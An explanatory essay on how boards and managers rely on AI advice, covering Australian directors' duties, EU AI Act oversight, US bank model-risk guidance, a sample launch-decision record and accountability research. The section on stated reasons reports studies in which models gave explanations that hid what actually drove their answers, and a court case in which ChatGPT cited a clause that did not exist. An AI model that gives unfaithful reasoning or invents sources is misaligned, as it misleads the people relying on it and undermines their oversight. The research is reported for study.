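### What directors owe when they rely on advice

Under section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act, a director must show the care and diligence of a reasonable person who held the same office in the same company. Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196* reproduces this test from a case about the casino company Star Entertainment, in which the court also commented on AI in the boardroom.

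Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance* reports that Justice Michael Lee criticised the directors' argument that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, because a board can control how much information it receives. The duty is also personal, so a director can't delegate it. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) recounts that Lee accepted that directors use AI to get through their papers, but objected to a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer summaries without an agreed policy. AAP's *Warning to boards as ex Star boss raked over the coals* quotes Lee: "The use of technology may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment."

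These remarks did not make anyone liable for using AI. The court dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors, although Neely calls the case a finding against a casino board. It found against only two executives, the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer, according to *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, a statement by ASIC, the regulator that brought the case. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that the non-executive directors were entitled to rely on those two to report serious risks.

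Directors probably could not rely on a model in the same way. Section 189 of the same Act presumes that a director's reliance on advice is reasonable if the adviser is, for example, a competent employee or a professional acting within their expertise, and if the director acts in good faith and independently assesses the advice. A model is neither an employee nor a professional. A finance director who uses a model to prepare a report might still qualify as an adviser, but the board would have to assess the report for itself.

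In another Australian case, *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, two director-shareholders asked ChatGPT how to remove a third. Neely reports that ChatGPT treated their colleague as an underperforming employee and cited a clause that was not in the company's constitution. The court found that the two directors had acted oppressively, and the judge said that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser".

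Other countries have similar rules but few AI cases. *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) reports a warning that South African directors who adopt a model's output as their own decision may lose the legal protection for honest business judgements. In Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor serious risks. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* found no final decision there applying this duty to AI governance failures.

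*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that boards already use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without formal rules. This could eventually raise the legal standard for directors. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) argues that once directors can analyse far more information, others may expect more diligence from them. A director might then have to explain why they did not use a model to look for problems in the launch plan.

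### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under the oversight rule, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply each system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

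The rule isn't yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

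A general assistant that advises on a product launch would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 would probably not cover it even after those dates. Even where it does apply, a provider can warn a manager about automation bias without making the manager any better at spotting a wrong answer. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that, by focusing on providers, the Act gives too little weight to design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance.

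When AI is used to identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 goes beyond informing the people who oversee it. It also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

### What US bank regulators expect

Banks have managed the risks of statistical models for much longer. The main US text was a 2011 guidance letter known as SR 11-7, until the federal bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Many articles on AI governance still cite the 2011 letter.

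The new guidance keeps effective challenge and outcomes analysis, two ideas that are useful well beyond banking. Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. A second copy of the same model might have the expertise, but it lacks independence and has no standing. Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what later happened, and the Federal Reserve recommends it especially where a model's design depends heavily on expert judgement.

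However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't apply to language models. It also isn't binding. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, confirms that regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance. It also announces plans to seek public comment on banks' use of AI.

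In November, the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is now the US government's term for AI. Under the framework, examiners look more at what could go wrong and how much authority a system has than at how advanced it is. For example, the OCC says a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that logic, a model that advises on a launch needs closer review when managers routinely approve whatever it recommends.

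The OCC's framework covers documentation, testing and independent challenge, but Morrison Foerster stresses in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published their own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. Most firms considering a launch aren't banks, so for them these texts are at most a source of good practice.

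### A record of the launch decision

Neely's test for board minutes is whether a stranger could tell the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning. The invented record below would pass, and it also contains the information the firm would need in order to learn from the decision later.

| Entry | Launch example |
|---|---|
| Question | If the firm launches in March 2027, will the product return 30 million by March 2029? |
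| Options | Launch, hold back, or take advance orders first |
| Commitment point | Signing the leases on 1 March 2027 |
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, used on 3 December 2026 without web search |
| Prompts and replies | All 20 conversations in full, ten with the manager's guess of 60% and ten without |
| Stated probabilities | Model: 30% without the guess and 45% with it. Manager: 60%. Past launches: 25% (three of 12) |
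| Dissent | The finance director says 20%, because a rival has leased a factory nearby |
| Decision | The board adopts 25% and will take advance orders before signing |
| Stop rule | No leases if there are fewer than 500 orders by 15 February |
| People affected | 40 new employees, who would lose their jobs if the product failed |
| Later outcome | Orders on 15 February 2027 and returns by March 2029, both still blank |

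The record shows why the board chose to wait. At a 25% chance of success, launching immediately would lose 2.5 million on average. If 60% of successful products and 20% of failures attract enough orders, as in the earlier market research example, the chance of getting enough is 30% (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2). Enough orders would raise the expected gain from launching to 5 million, so waiting is worth 1.5 million on average (0.3 × 5), before the cost of collecting the orders.

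The firm should save every conversation, including those that don't support its decision. Suppose the model's estimates vary around 25% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a manager asks five times and keeps only the highest answer, that answer will average about 37%, above the break-even point. The firm should also record the exact model version, because the provider may change or withdraw it before anyone reviews the decision. As with Jadad's stop rules, the firm should write down the 500-order limit before the orders come in, or it may decide afterwards that 400 were enough.

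The firm should keep records of rejected launches too. Nobody will learn whether those products would have sold, but the firm can still score early forecasts, such as predictions of the number of advance orders.

### Stated reasons and real ones

A complete record can still mislead if the model's written reasons are not what produced its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its conclusion.

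In 2023, Miles Turpin and others tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They pushed two early models towards wrong answers, either by making option A the right answer to every example question or by having the user suggest a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. Instead, the models gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

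Models that reason at length before answering also leave things out of their written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both and may have quite different rates. Written reasoning is also likely to be more faithful when a model needs the steps to get the answer, as in a long calculation, but a model can give a probability for a launch without such steps.

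People can also be wrong about why they made a judgement. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. A manager's explanation of a launch decision may be no more reliable than a model's.

A firm can test a model's stated reasons in a way that it can't easily test a manager's. Suppose a model estimates 45% and gives strong survey results as the reason. The firm can start new conversations that leave out the survey or replace its results with poor ones. If the average estimate stays at 45%, the survey was probably not the reason, although other evidence could have supported the same estimate. Recording the results of this test would do more to justify the estimate than further explanation.

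### Does having to explain a decision improve it?

In August 2026, the *Academy of Management Review* published a paper by Dirk Lindebaum and others that describes two ways AI could affect managers' practical wisdom. According to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026), they think managers under time pressure will use AI as a shortcut, ask fewer questions and learn less from experience, and that their judgement will gradually weaken. But managers who know they must justify a decision may use AI to challenge their own assumptions, which may improve their judgement.

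Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* that the paper presents a theory, not an experiment. Nordqvist cites a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The workers described their own behaviour, so the survey can't show that AI caused the difference.

The evidence of lost skill is more direct in medicine. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, after doctors began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from judging a market.

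The optimistic part of the theory is Lindebaum's argument that gaps in a model's explanations will push managers to think harder. This depends on managers noticing the gaps, but a language model rarely leaves visible ones because it can produce a fluent reason for almost any recommendation. A busy manager may copy that reason into the record.

Whether accountability helps also depends on the audience. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When people know the audience's views, they tend to move towards those views. If everyone knows that the chief executive wants the launch, a manager who must defend an estimate may just look for better arguments for launching. The firm could ask for the estimate and the reasons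 before the chief executive has expressed a view.

### Whom the record protects

Managers may also make a worse decision because it is easier to defend. In a 2019 survey of 950 managers at a public administration, Florian Artinger and others found that about a quarter of their most important decisions were defensive, meaning they passed over the option they thought best in order to protect themselves. A model makes this easier because it can quickly produce a long, balanced analysis supporting the choice that is safer for the manager. A manager might also avoid asking the model whether a product could hurt customers, because the answer would stay on file.

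A legal standard can clear people without preventing harm, as it did in the Star case. According to Clayton Utz, the directors' papers contained some of the relevant information, but it was sometimes buried in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports. The directors could reasonably rely on what management had told them. That was a good reason not to hold them liable, but it did not reduce the casino's exposure to money laundering.

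Records can also be used against the people who keep them. Neely notes that in the ChatGPT case, the court used emails and an AI-drafted plan that the two directors had shared on private accounts. Without those documents, the third shareholder would have found it harder to show what had happened.

The firm's customers and its 40 new employees wouldn't normally see its launch record. The record would help them more if someone outside the project kept a copy from the day of the decision, so that nobody could improve it later. It would also help if that person could delay the signing when the entry on people affected was blank. The firm could also tell new employees, before they leave their old jobs, that it gives the product a 50% chance of success.
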